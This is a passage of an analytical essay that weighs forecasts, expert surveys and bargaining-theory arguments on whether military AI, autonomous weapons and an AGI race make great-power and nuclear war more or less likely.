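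The question about a world war five years after AGI comes closer to measuring AI's effect. The median was 10% in late 2024 and 8% by October 2025, when 60 people had answered, according to Metaculus' *Will a new war or a substantial escalation to a previous war* (2025), which lists it as a related question. The 31% forecast of autumn 2024 implies an annual risk equivalent to a 7% chance of a world war in any five years. Dividing 10% by 7% gives a risk ratio of about 1.4.

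But the title also fits a world war that starts before AGI arrives. If AGI came ten years after the forecast, the question would cover fifteen years, and the same annual risk would give 20%. On that reading, the 10% answer implies a lower annual risk than the general forecast does. With so few forecasters and two possible readings, we can't tell from this question whether AGI raises or lowers the risk.

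### Professional forecasts of AI in nuclear command

The study by Wehsener and colleagues comes from Metaculus and the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank on the US West Coast. The institute's staff imagined worst-case scenarios between the United States and China and looked for trends that would have to combine to produce them. They then worked with Metaculus to turn the trends into questions for Pro Forecasters, most of which had a deadline at the start of 2028.

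The forecasters gave a 20% chance that the United States would build an artificial neural network into its nuclear command, control and communications by 2028 and that the public would know about it by 2038. They put the chance for China at 15%. A neural network is the type of software behind most modern AI, and nuclear command, control and communications are the systems a government uses to direct its nuclear forces.

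To count, the network would have to be essential to one of several tasks, though older software could check its results. The tasks included choosing targets and removing noise from a signal. A mistake in choosing targets could kill a city's population, while a noise filter is a small part of a larger system that people and other software can check. The forecasters thought noise removal and planning missile trajectories were more likely uses, perhaps with conventional software running alongside. The 20% is therefore mostly a forecast of limited uses, rather than of a machine that can order a launch.

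The forecasters thought China more likely than the United States to adopt neural networks, because China had made AI a strategic priority and had fewer old systems that would slow adoption. The published figure for China is lower than the one for the United States because the question also required adoption to become public, which the forecasters thought less likely in China.

One forecaster's numbers show how this works. The chance that the event happens and becomes public is the chance that it happens multiplied by the chance that it becomes public if it does:

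- United States: 60% × 35% = 21%
- China: 70% × 15% = 10.5%

This forecaster thought it more likely than not that both countries would put neural networks into their nuclear systems. A reader who saw only the products would think it unlikely in either country. The forecaster's numbers imply a 39% chance that the United States does it in secret and a 59.5% chance that China does.

They also imply that a "no" on this question would be poor evidence that a government had kept AI out of its nuclear command. The forecaster gave a 79% probability to 2038 arriving with no report of an American system, made up of 39% for a secret system and 40% for no system. If that happened, the chance that a system existed by 2028 would still be 39/79, or 49%. For China it would be 59.5/89.5, or 66%.

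The forecasters gave a 19% chance of an air or sea incident between US and Chinese forces with a military casualty before 2028. More patrols in the South China Sea raised their estimate, while the use of drones lowered it because drones carry no crew. They also thought that tension might make both governments more careful, and that better long-range tracking would let their forces keep further apart.

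The argument about drones applies only partly to AI, since a person can fly a drone remotely. It also concerns casualties, but a government might still retaliate for a lost drone. Even so, it is a specific reason why unmanned systems could make one route to war less likely, and it came from people with good forecasting records.

A 19% chance over a little more than five years is about 4% a year if spread evenly. At that rate, the chance of such an incident in the time remaining would be 5% if none had happened by October 2026.

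The forecasters gave a 27% chance of Chinese military action in contested territory before 2028. To count, Chinese troops had to enter another country or cross a line of control into disputed land, and at least five people had to die in the fighting. The forecasters started with how often China had fought over territory, including on the Indian border, then adjusted for recent events. Several expected China to try to take territory from Taiwan at some point, but saw the difficulty of an invasion, the state of China's navy and its dependence on exports to the West as short-term obstacles. They considered the Kinmen Islands, which Taiwan governs, more vulnerable. Russia's failures in Ukraine might have made Chinese leaders more cautious, although some forecasters thought those leaders could be as overconfident as Russia's had been.

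The forecasters disagreed about how to count the 2020 clash in the Galwan Valley, which killed 20 Indian soldiers. They could not tell from public information exactly where the fighting had taken place or whether Chinese troops had crossed the line of control. Because they still could not classify the clash two years later, they could not be sure of the base rate.

The study's forecasters also gave a 5% chance that China would drop its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and an 8% chance of a Chinese nuclear test, both by 2028. They generally believed that the chance of a test was higher than 8% but that the public might not hear of it.

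One set of forecasts, which can already be compared with events, estimated when the United States and China would each deploy an armed unmanned vessel, remotely steered or autonomous, outside tests and exercises. For the United States, the median date was September 2025 and the quartiles were May 2024 and November 2027. For China, the median was May 2026, with a 29% chance that it would not happen until after January 2028. Since 2005, Israel had had an unmanned boat that could carry a remote-controlled gun, so the forecasters did not think technology was the obstacle. Some suspected that the United States and China had both already deployed such vessels in secret.

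Both median dates have passed. In a passage on naval drones, Grey Dynamics' *Multi-Domain Drone Warfare* mentions a US attack from the sea on an Iranian submarine facility at Bandar Abbas in mid-July, apparently in 2026. If the US Navy used armed unmanned vessels there for the first time, that first use came about ten months after the median date and well within the interquartile range. That would be a reasonable result for the forecasters, but it is one case and the description is brief.

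The study includes forecasts of AI in nuclear command and of a US–China clash, but none of a clash given AI in nuclear command. Multiplying the two probabilities, 20% and 19%, gives a 3.8% chance of both only if neither event affects the other, and a risk ratio is meant to measure that effect.

### Sentinel's forecasts for 2026

Sentinel is a team that searches the news for signs of global catastrophe and asks a small group of forecasters about what it finds. *Sentinel Global Risks Watch* (Sempere, 2026) reports their answers each week as an overall figure and a range, which seems to run from the lowest individual answer to the highest.

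At the end of December 2025, Sentinel's forecasters gave an 8.6% chance (range 2.2% to 20%) that a drone attack would kill more than 10 people in an advanced economy in 2026. If that happened, they gave a 16% chance that an attack would kill more than 100. Multiplying the two gives an overall chance of about 1.4% for an attack that kills more than 100. The forecasters noted that such attacks had been rare, but that drones had recently killed over 100 people in Sudan and that terrorist groups copy each other.

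The forecast covers attacks by states as well as by terrorists. Sentinel used the International Monetary Fund's list of advanced economies, which includes Israel and the Baltic states, so an Iranian or Russian strike could count. The drones need not be autonomous, so the 8.6% is a forecast about drones in general, and most of that probability might remain if nobody used AI.

Sentinel's forecasts of fighting between states are often much higher than the annual risk of a world war, because small clashes count and the forecasters are responding to a current crisis. In December 2025 they estimated a 14% chance that a clash between Russia and an EU country would kill more than 10 people by the end of 2026. They also estimated a 60% chance that the US would attack Venezuelan territory in the first quarter of 2026, and by early January the US had ousted the country's president, Nicolás Maduro.

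In April 2026 they gave a 20% chance that hostilities between the United States and Iran would continue until Americans voted on 3 November, with answers ranging from 5% to 40%. They thought President Trump wanted to move on, but that Middle Eastern wars that had lasted this long tended to continue. In August, Sentinel reported that the United States had resumed its strikes and that the war had widened, though Trump said a deal was taking shape. None of these forecasts isolates AI's role in starting or prolonging the fighting.

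### Forecasts made by AI systems

AI systems now produce forecasts too. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published in July 2026, explains that a company takes a general model such as Claude or ChatGPT and adds software that leads it through a long research process, sometimes with several copies of the model working on different parts. The blog's author asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The system gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources, in a run that took five minutes and cost $8. A system from another company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%.

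The best AI forecasting systems predict almost as well as the best people on short-term questions. Preseen's system came third, behind two humans, in a recent Metaculus tournament of about fifty questions, including one on whether the United States would attack Iran. Metaculus users gave a 95% chance that an AI system would win one of these tournaments before 2030.

There seems to be no published forecast by such a system of a great-power war or a war caused by AI. The nearest figures concern a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, with technical checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. The author, who supports such a treaty, did not accept these numbers. He argued that the systems have a track record on elections and on wars in the next year, but much less of one on unusual events that would change whole societies.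 Forecasts of a war between nuclear powers in the 2040s would have the same problem.

AI forecasters could help estimate the risk ratio. Astral Codex Ten suggests asking an AI system directly for a causal effect, which conditional questions on a betting market cannot isolate. The system has no money at stake and no reason to exploit the wording. A researcher could ask how likely a US–China war would be if both countries were equally hostile but neither had autonomous weapons, then vary the conditions hundreds of times for a few dollars each. But nobody could score the answers, because only one of the two worlds, with or without autonomous weapons, will exist.

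## Surveys and panels of experts

The most direct attempt to ask experts about AI's part in causing a war was in August 2020, when three researchers wrote to 135 people working on AI safety and governance and received 75 replies.

### War as a share of AI catastrophes

The researchers asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, defined as human extinction or another permanent loss of most of what humanity values. Respondents then assigned probabilities to five scenarios and a category for everything else. In three scenarios, people lose control of the future to AI systems, suddenly or gradually. The other two are war and the deliberate misuse of AI outside war.

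In the war scenario, humans fight each other and AI makes the war worse. People must deliberately cause a catastrophe that would not have happened without AI, using AI-enabled, nuclear or other weapons. A nuclear war that leaders began because they trusted a faulty AI assessment would qualify, even if no autonomous weapon took part. If two unmanned submarines started shooting on their own, the war would qualify only if people then chose to escalate it.

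Under this definition, the catastrophe would not have happened without AI, but the war itself might have. The answers therefore combine the chance that AI causes a war with the chance that it makes one far deadlier.

The median answer for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. So respondents as a group thought war was about as likely to be the cause of a catastrophe as a single hostile superintelligence, which had received much more attention.

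Respondents disagreed widely, even though the medians were similar across scenarios. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, while 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios. The middle half of the answers spanned 15 to 31 percentage points, depending on the scenario. Respondents' median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 (picked at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about the probabilities for a fair die).

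The mean answers were all between 15% and 25%. Means are probably better for dividing a total among several scenarios, because the medians here add up to at most 82.5%. Using the mean would give war a larger share than the 10% to 12.5% based on the median.

To turn war's share into an ordinary probability, one has to multiply it by the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe at all:

**P(war catastrophe) = P(AI catastrophe) × P(war, given an AI catastrophe)**

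People disagree even more about how likely an AI catastrophe is than about war's share of that risk. In a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risks, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. If war accounts for 10% to 12.5% of the risk, the experts' figure implies a 0.3% to 0.38% chance of an AI-caused war that ends in catastrophe, and the superforecasters' figure implies about 0.04% to 0.05%. Both results are probably a little low, since a catastrophe can be existential without killing everyone.

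Even the lower result is well above the 0.005% that Clare assumed for AI in his estimate of extinction through great-power war. This gap is a reason to doubt his number, but it isn't strong evidence for the others.

Multiplying one group's answer by another's can also mislead. Suppose one researcher thinks an AI catastrophe is 40% likely and that war would be the cause in 5% of cases, which implies a 2% chance of a catastrophe caused by war. A second thinks a catastrophe is only 2% likely but that war would be the cause half the time, which implies a 1% chance. If we average their answers first and then multiply, we get 21% × 27.5%, or nearly 6%, far more than either believes. The 2020 respondents would have had to give both numbers to avoid this problem.

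### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, now regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel has 339 experts, including AI scientists, economists and people from industry and policy research. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Recent survey waves have covered robotics, the economy, and security and geopolitics.

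The experts' median can give a false impression of agreement here too. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts. Replacing the panel's median with the forecast of one randomly chosen expert could therefore change the estimate a lot.

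Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered catastrophic risks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

Both experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happened, there was a 50% chance it would happen by 2035. The experts gave the event a 62% chance, which implies about a 31% chance of it happening by 2035 (62% × 50%).

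Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems ranked third among the sources that forecasters expected, after errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure and after cyberattacks. The ranking is based on how often people mentioned each source, so it doesn't provide a separate probability for military systems.

Fifty deaths is also a twentieth of the usual threshold for an interstate war. An autonomous drone that hit a crowded shelter by mistake during an existing war could meet the question's threshold in one strike without affecting whether states go to war. An AI error that shut down a power grid could meet it without a single death. The 62% therefore shows that experts expect serious accidents and attacks involving AI, but it is a very poor guide to how likely they think a war is.

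The panel also forecast the probability of a global catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute asked for separate forecasts for slow AI progress by 2030, where AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress, where AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's forecast of an AI-related global catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
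|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, a fivefold increase. For a catastrophe from any cause, the median estimate was 15% if progress is rapid. If progress is slow, the median expert attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI, which implies a total of about 6.7%. Rapid progress would then multiply the overall risk by a little more than two, a smaller increase than for AI-related risk alone.

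This resembles a risk ratio, but it compares two speeds of AI progress rather than worlds with and without AI. It also covers everything that could kill a tenth of humanity, including pandemics and AI takeover, rather than war alone.

The figures also do not show how many of the AI-related catastrophes are wars. In their written explanations, some forecasters argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others saw the main dangers besides AI as separate from it. If two nuclear powers fought after an AI system misjudged one side's intentions, the first group would probably call this an AI-related catastrophe, while some of the second might call it a nuclear war.

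We can make a rough estimate using war's share of AI-related catastrophes in the 2020 survey, 10% to 12.5%. That would put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe through war by 2100 at 1% to 1.25% if progress is rapid and 0.2% to 0.25% if it is slow. Both ranges fall within the 0.08% to 3% implied by Clare's work for a war from any cause that kills a tenth of humanity.

War's true share of catastrophes is probably higher at the 10% threshold than among those that end in extinction. A war could easily kill 800 million people and leave the rest alive, whereas a hostile superintelligence that had killed a tenth of humanity would have little reason to stop there.

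Combining the estimates for rapid progress (10%) and slow progress (2%) into one requires a probability that progress will be rapid. If that probability were 20%, and slow progress were the only alternative, the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 would be 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. If it were 50%, the chance would be 6%.

Some evidence suggests that the panel underestimates how fast AI improves. In Wave 8, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists forecast how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open and more than seven months of the year left, the testing organisation METR added a model that could complete tasks of 3 hours and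 6 minutes. This is only one measure, but it is a reason to give the rapid scenario more weight than the panel might.

Wave 9 also includes a forecast that bears indirectly on war. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. With fewer democracies, more pairs of large states could plausibly go to war. The institute did not ask how much this would raise the probability of war.

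### Nuclear war and new military technology

The largest survey of nuclear experts contains little about AI, but it provides the best expert estimates for the kind of war that people most fear AI could cause. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median estimate was 5% among experts, 1% among superforecasters and 10% in a sample of the American public. Over about twenty years, these come to annual risks of roughly 0.25%, 0.05% and 0.5%.

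Among the experts and superforecasters, the median participant spent nine hours on two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words to explain the forecasts. Most participants were based in the United States or Western Europe, and very few came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, where several of the wars they were forecasting would take place.

Participants who were more worried about nuclear war often mentioned new military technologies, along with current conflicts, the spread of nuclear weapons and the decline of arms control. Those who were less worried pointed to the long success of deterrence and improved safety mechanisms. These explanations show that some experts think technology adds to the risk, but don't measure how much it adds.

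The median participant thought that making nuclear-armed submarines easier to detect would not change the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. Nuclear powers keep some of their missiles on submarines so that they can retaliate even after a surprise attack. If better sensors, and AI to interpret their data, made the submarines easier to find, a government might be tempted to strike first. This is one of the more widely discussed routes from AI to nuclear war, and the median answer should lower our confidence in it, although some participants may still have expected a large effect.

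Political events had a much larger effect on the forecasts:

- The median participant thought that a violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk. The median expert gave such a conflict a 5% chance and the median superforecaster 1.8%.
- The median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought that an invasion would roughly double the risk.
- The median expert also gave a 25% chance that Iran would acquire nuclear weapons by 2030, which would raise the risk by half.

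These multipliers compare the risk after an event with the expert's overall forecast, which already includes the chance that the event happens. A risk ratio compares it with the risk if the event does not happen, and is therefore larger. For example, an expert might put the overall risk at 5%, give an invasion of Taiwan a 25% chance and think an invasion would raise the risk to 10%. Invasion then contributes 25% × 10%, or 2.5 percentage points, of the overall risk. The other 2.5 points come from the 75% of cases without an invasion, so the risk in those cases is 2.5/75, or 3.3%. The risk ratio is 10/3.3, or about 3, whereas the multiplier is 10/5, or 2.

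Researchers could estimate r for AI in the same way, by asking nuclear experts to estimate the chance that a nuclear power gives AI a role in its nuclear command and the risk of catastrophe if it does. The result would share the bias of other conditional forecasts, but at least the same people would supply both numbers.

Williams and colleagues asked how much the risk would fall if every nuclear power reviewed its safeguards against accidental or inadvertent use. The median expert estimated a 20% reduction, and the median superforecaster 10%. The median expert therefore probably attributes at least a fifth of the risk to accidents and misjudgements, since a review can't remove more risk than these create. Faulty AI warnings and recommendations would add to this part of the risk.

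*Negative Multiplicity* (Favaro, Renic and Kühn, 2022), a study from a peace research institute in Hamburg, asked more directly about AI. Thirty experts assessed how twelve emerging military technologies would affect international stability up to 2040, each answering 54 questions about every technology. The questions about stability concerned two pairs of countries, the United States and Russia, and the United States and China.

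The researchers divided stability into two parts. Arms race stability means that rivals have little reason to keep building more or better weapons. Crisis stability means that neither side has a strong reason to strike first when a confrontation looks likely to turn into war. Crisis stability is more closely related to the probability of war.

The experts expected AI in weapons, cyber operations and information warfare to weaken both kinds of stability. They expected AI in command, communications, intelligence and surveillance to strengthen both, because it could give leaders a clearer picture of what was happening. Anti-satellite weapons and AI-enhanced information warfare were the two technologies that stood out as especially bad for crisis stability.

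These answers suggest that a single risk ratio for military AI would combine effects that raise the risk with effects that lower it. The ratio could be above 1 for autonomous weapons and below 1 for some decision-support systems, which overlap with the second use.

The Hamburg experts expected six of the twelve technologies, including quantum computing for intelligence work, to strengthen crisis stability. Their negative view of AI weapons is somewhat more informative because they did not see every new technology as a danger. But Favaro and colleagues collected scores rather than probabilities, so an answer of "weaken" could mean a 1% increase in risk or a doubling. The experts also answered before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, so they could not draw on the drone war that followed.

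### The gap between experts and superforecasters

Superforecasters often give much lower probabilities of extreme disasters than experts do, but the two groups agree more closely about other questions.

| Event | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 (asked in 2022) | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people by 2045 (2024) | 5% | 1% |
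| Nuclear weapons cut the world population by at least 10% by 2100 (2022) | 8% | 4% |
| An AI-driven event kills 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2050 (2026) | 62% | 70% |
| Most LEAP panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists (2026) | 80% | 80% |

Experts give a probability of extinction from AI about eight times as high as superforecasters do, but superforecasters give the higher probability for the smaller AI disaster. Both groups expect AGI at nearly the same time, with a median year of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters if it comes before 2100. The comparison is loose because the surveys covered different experts in different years, but it suggests that the groups disagree less about how capable AI will become than about whether harm will grow into a catastrophe.

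Experts may give higher probabilities than superforecasters partly because of who becomes an expert. People who think nuclear war or an AI catastrophe is very unlikely have less reason to spend a career studying it, so surveys of specialists tend to miss them. Superforecasters are selected for their accuracy on many kinds of questions. They probably start from base rates, which give low probabilities for events that have never happened.

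Experts may know of weaknesses in a warning system or command structure that a generalist would overlook. The superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on questions that could be settled within a few years, while most of the forecasts in the table run for decades.

Older surveys offer a little evidence about whether expertise changes the forecast. Williams and colleagues cite one from 1997, in which 11 nuclear experts gave a median 29% chance that nuclear weapons would be used in combat within fifty years. The median was 30% among 23 people who followed current affairs but had no special training. In another survey, from 2005, 79 security experts gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, but that is only weak evidence against a 20% forecast.

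The choice of group can matter more than any assumption about AI. If AI multiplied the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 1.5, it would account for about 1.7 percentage points of the experts' 5% and about 0.3 points of the superforecasters' 1%. The superforecasters' numbers seem the better guide to the next few years, because they have shown their accuracy over that range. For 2045 or 2100, no comparable record favours either group.

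### Shares of respondents and probabilities

Some of the most alarming percentages in this field are shares of respondents who expect a war, not estimates of its probability. In late 2024, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, asked 357 strategists and foresight specialists whether they expected another world war by 2035. It defined this as a conflict among great powers on several fronts, with no minimum number of deaths. *Global Foresight 2025* (2025) reports that 40% said yes. The next survey, in November and December 2025, asked 447 people from 72 countries about the period to 2036. *Global Foresight 2036* reports that more than 40% expected a world war.

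The 40% is the share of respondents who think a world war will happen, which can be very different from the probability they would give it. If respondents said yes only to events they thought more likely than not, the share would have been 0% if all 357 had put the chance at 45%, and 100% if they had all put it at 55%.

We can work out how much the share does reveal. Suppose that everyone who said yes had a probability above 50% in mind and everyone else had one below it. The average would be lowest if the first group thought the chance was barely above 50% and the second thought it was zero:

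**0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 0% = 20%**

It would be highest if the first group was certain of war and the second thought the chance was just under 50%:

**0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 50% = 70%**

The average probability could therefore be anything from about 20% to about 70%, and the median would be below 50%. The average could be lower still if some people answer yes when they consider a war only a serious possibility.

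The Atlantic Council cites, alongside its 40% survey result, a probability estimate by the historian and former diplomat Philip Zelikow, who had put the chance of "worldwide warfare" at 20% to 30%. Zelikow was warning of an unusually dangerous period, but if he had answered the survey with the outcome he thought more likely, he would have said no.

Changes in a share can be misleading too. In the 2024 survey, 48% of respondents expected someone to use nuclear weapons within ten years. A year later, 22% did. The 26-point drop could mean that many people had become much less worried. But it would also occur if 26% of respondents had lowered their estimates from 55% to 45%, which would reduce the average probability by only 2.6 points.

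Survey estimates about Taiwan call for the same caution. Over three Atlantic Council surveys, the share of respondents who thought China would try to take the island by force within a decade rose from 50% to 65% and then to 70%. In the nuclear study, the median expert gave a 25% chance of an invasion by 2030. If the annual risk stayed the same, the chance over ten years would be roughly 40%, so this expert would probably have disagreed that China would try within a decade. The Atlantic Council's respondents may be more pessimistic, or they may have counted a blockade or the seizure of a small island as an attempt to take Taiwan by force.

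The Atlantic Council's results still show where specialists expect a war to begin. Among those who foresaw a world war in the later survey, 43% named Taiwan or the East and South China Seas as the likely trigger, 25% Eastern Europe and 13% the Middle East. But the council did not ask whether AI would contribute. Its respondents were fairly optimistic about AI in general. Over the next decade, 56% expected it to have a positive effect on global affairs, while 32% did not.

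Survey questions that ask people to predict the share of respondents who will hold a view can also cause problems. The outcome of some LEAP questions depends on what the panelists themselves will say in future, such as whether most of them will agree that AGI exists. A forecaster might think that AGI has arrived but expect most colleagues to deny it. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its own account of one such question, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

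The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed 350 foreign policy experts about AI and the world order in 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that over 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented, and that more than 70% considered a serious AI accident the most likely trigger for change. In the questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, CFR asked how a military conflict or acute crisis between the United States and China would affect the spread of AI capabilities and the coherence of AI governance, so the answers give no probability that such a conflict will happen or that AI will help cause it.

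## Arguments on whether AI makes war more or less likely

Records of past wars and surveys of experts give no direct estimate of the risk ratio, so arguments about whether AI makes war more or less likely rest largely on theories of why states fight. The most widely used theory is the bargaining model of war, and the political scientist James Fearon set out its best-known version in 1995. War kills people and costs money, so two governments that knew how a war would end would both be better off agreeing to that result without fighting. The model is meant to explain why they sometimes fail to agree.

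### The bargaining model

Suppose states A and B both claim a territory worth 100, and the winner of a war would take all of it. A puts its chance of winning at 0.6, while B puts A's chance at 0.5. War would cost each side 10.

A expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from a war, so it will accept any settlement that gives it at least 50. B expects 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40, so it will concede up to 60. Any split that gives A between 50 and 60 suits both, even though they disagree about who would win.

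If autonomous weapons cut the cost of war to 2 for each side, A demands at least 58 and B concedes at most 52. No split now satisfies both. In general, a deal exists if:

**cost to A + cost to B ≥ (A's estimate − B's estimate) × value of the prize**

Both estimates are of A's chance of winning. In the example, the disagreement is worth 10, and the combined cost of war falls from 20 to 4.

| Situation | Least A accepts | Most B concedes | Is a deal possible? |
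|---|---|---|---|
| War costs each side 10 | 50 | 60 | Yes |
| War costs each side 2 | 58 | 52 | No |
| War costs A 2 and B 10 | 58 | 60 | Yes |
| War costs each side 2, and both put A's chance at 0.55 | 53 | 57 | Yes |
| War costs each side 10, both put A's chance at 0.55, and striking first adds 15 points to the attacker's chance | 60 | 50 | No |

Reducing the lives and money a war is expected to consume doesn't by itself lead to fighting. If the two sides agree about the odds of winning and neither gains by striking first, there is always a deal both prefer to war, however small their expected losses. If only A's expected losses fall, A gets a better settlement, and in this example the peace holds.

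The model treats each state as a single person who weighs gains against losses. It leaves out accidents and leaders who gain from a war while other people suffer the losses.

### Fewer soldiers at risk

In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues argue that governments will start more wars if machines do the fighting, because fewer dead soldiers mean less opposition at home. They make what they consider an optimistic assumption, that the weapons work well and kill no more civilians than soldiers would, so their argument doesn't depend on malfunctions. They expect the danger to grow as the weapons improve.

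They expect two kinds of extra conflict. A strong state could invade a weak one with less political trouble, and major powers could slide into "low intensity" fighting with each other, which might then escalate.

For this to happen, the fear of casualties must be what restrains a government now. Machines must also replace soldiers rather than fight beside them, which is why Simmons-Edler and colleagues want armies to keep a significant human presence on the battlefield. And the other side must have no other way to inflict enough harm to deter the government. Their own prediction that weaker states will answer robot armies with terrorism, assassination and attacks on civilians partly undermines the argument on this last condition. A government that foresaw those attacks would have another reason to avoid war, though leaders may well underestimate them.

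The RAND doctoral dissertation *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) uses game theory to model a confrontation between major powers over a third country. It finds that autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving an attacker's prospects, lowering the economic cost of fighting and increasing its political benefits. None of these effects is certain, and each would give US rivals only a marginal incentive to use force. In the dissertation's opinion study of Russians, robots had no significant effect on support for a military intervention.

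Autonomous weapons can also make an invasion harder. In *Wars of the future will replace old risks with new ones*, an article for the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Kavanagh argues that cheap, precise drones and missiles let small states fight large armies to a stalemate. She expects leaders to keep using force but to avoid ground campaigns and turn to sabotage, cyberattacks and long-range strikes, which take little to start. If she is right, the risk ratio could be below 1 for invasions and above 1 for wars fought at a distance with missiles and drones.

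More small conflicts need not mean more great-power wars. *Revisiting the stability-instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare* traces an old argument that nuclear weapons deter nuclear war but allow fighting at lower levels. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought nuclear weapons might even cause a "spate of smaller wars", and neither he nor his colleague Robert Jervis was confident that states could keep such wars small. The added risk of a major war depends on how often smaller conflicts escalate. If AI raised the number of clashes between two nuclear powers from one a decade to two, and one clash in fifty became a major war, the risk of a major war would rise by about two percentage points per decade.

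### Fighting at machine speed

A "flash war" would begin when automated systems on two sides react to each other faster than people can intervene. For example, an unmanned boat might mistake a rival vessel's turn for an attack and fire. The rival's system would fire back, and other weapons nearby would join in before any officer understood what had happened. TRT World's *Rise of the military machine* argues that responses within milliseconds remove the time for deliberation that used to slow escalation. Senior national security figures interviewed for Pruet, Makanju and colleagues' *AI and International Security* (2026), a paper from OpenAI, also worried that AI would shorten the time for decisions.

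A flash war requires both governments to let their autonomous weapons fire without human approval, and to deploy them close enough to attack each other. Leaders must then treat the exchange as an attack rather than a malfunction. Two governments that want peace could stop fighting and blame the software. But a government that had attacked on purpose could offer the same excuse, so a rival might not believe it even when it is true.

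*Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, objects that researchers have supported claims about flash wars mainly with imagined scenarios and illustrative games, and have not tested those claims. It also argues that wars are so rare that software trained on past data would normally favour a more ordinary explanation than war for a rival's behaviour, and that senior leaders are unlikely to hand all their decisions to an algorithm.

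The point about rare wars is reasonable for software that warns a government of a coming attack, but it does not apply to weapons. A ship's defensive gun only has to classify an approaching object as a threat, not estimate the probability of war, and it can misclassify one in peacetime. The point about leaders is stronger, because after a few minutes of accidental shooting, people would still have to decide whether to keep fighting.

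The risk of accidental war depends on how often autonomous systems cause exchanges of fire between great powers and how often those exchanges lead to war. If they caused one accidental exchange every five years, and 1% of these led to war, they would add 0.2 percentage points to the annual risk of war. If the annual risk without AI were 2%, this would raise it to 2.2%, a risk ratio of 1.1.

CSIS sees another danger, which would make an existing war deadlier rather than start a new one. Modern forces find targets and direct weapons to them using sensors, communication links and software, together called battle networks. Because forces depend on these networks, each side will want to attack the other's. A government that suddenly lost its sensors might fear that a nuclear strike was coming. In the worst case, the attack could trigger an automated system designed to launch nuclear weapons, such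 as the Soviet "dead hand".

### Fear of a sudden shift in power

States can also go to war when they agree about the odds, if one of them expects to become much weaker. Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 100 over the next ten years and 300 after that, and either side would lose 10 by fighting. B has an even chance of winning a war today, so fighting now is worth 0.5 × 400 − 10 = 190 to B. If B waits, A will develop advanced AI and have a 90% chance of winning, so a later war would be worth only 0.1 × 300 − 10 = 20 to B. Even if A let B have the whole territory for the first ten years, B could expect only 100 + 20 = 120 from waiting, which is less than it expects from fighting now.

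A could promise B a generous share of the later 300, but would have little reason to keep its word once it was stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The problem disappears if the shift in power is small. If A's chance rose only to 60%, a later war would be worth 110 to B, and A could keep the peace by giving B at least 80 of the first 100.

An attack also has to work. B gains nothing by bombing a data centre if A can soon rebuild it or has copies of the software elsewhere.

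*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains conflicting views on how much a race to build AGI would make states fear falling behind. Fearon argues in his chapter that AGI won't end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers, because even a state with a huge economic and military lead could not safely invade a rival that could destroy its cities. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that falls behind has much less to fear from waiting, and starting a war would put its own survival at risk.

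The defence analyst Karl Mueller answers in his chapter that leaders act on what they believe, so a government might attack because it wrongly thought a rival was about to gain the means to disarm it. Mueller considers three ways to avert an attack on AI facilities: protect or hide them, threaten retaliation, or offer the rival something valuable, such as shared technology. Threats work poorly against cyberattacks and sabotage because the victim may not be able to prove who was responsible.

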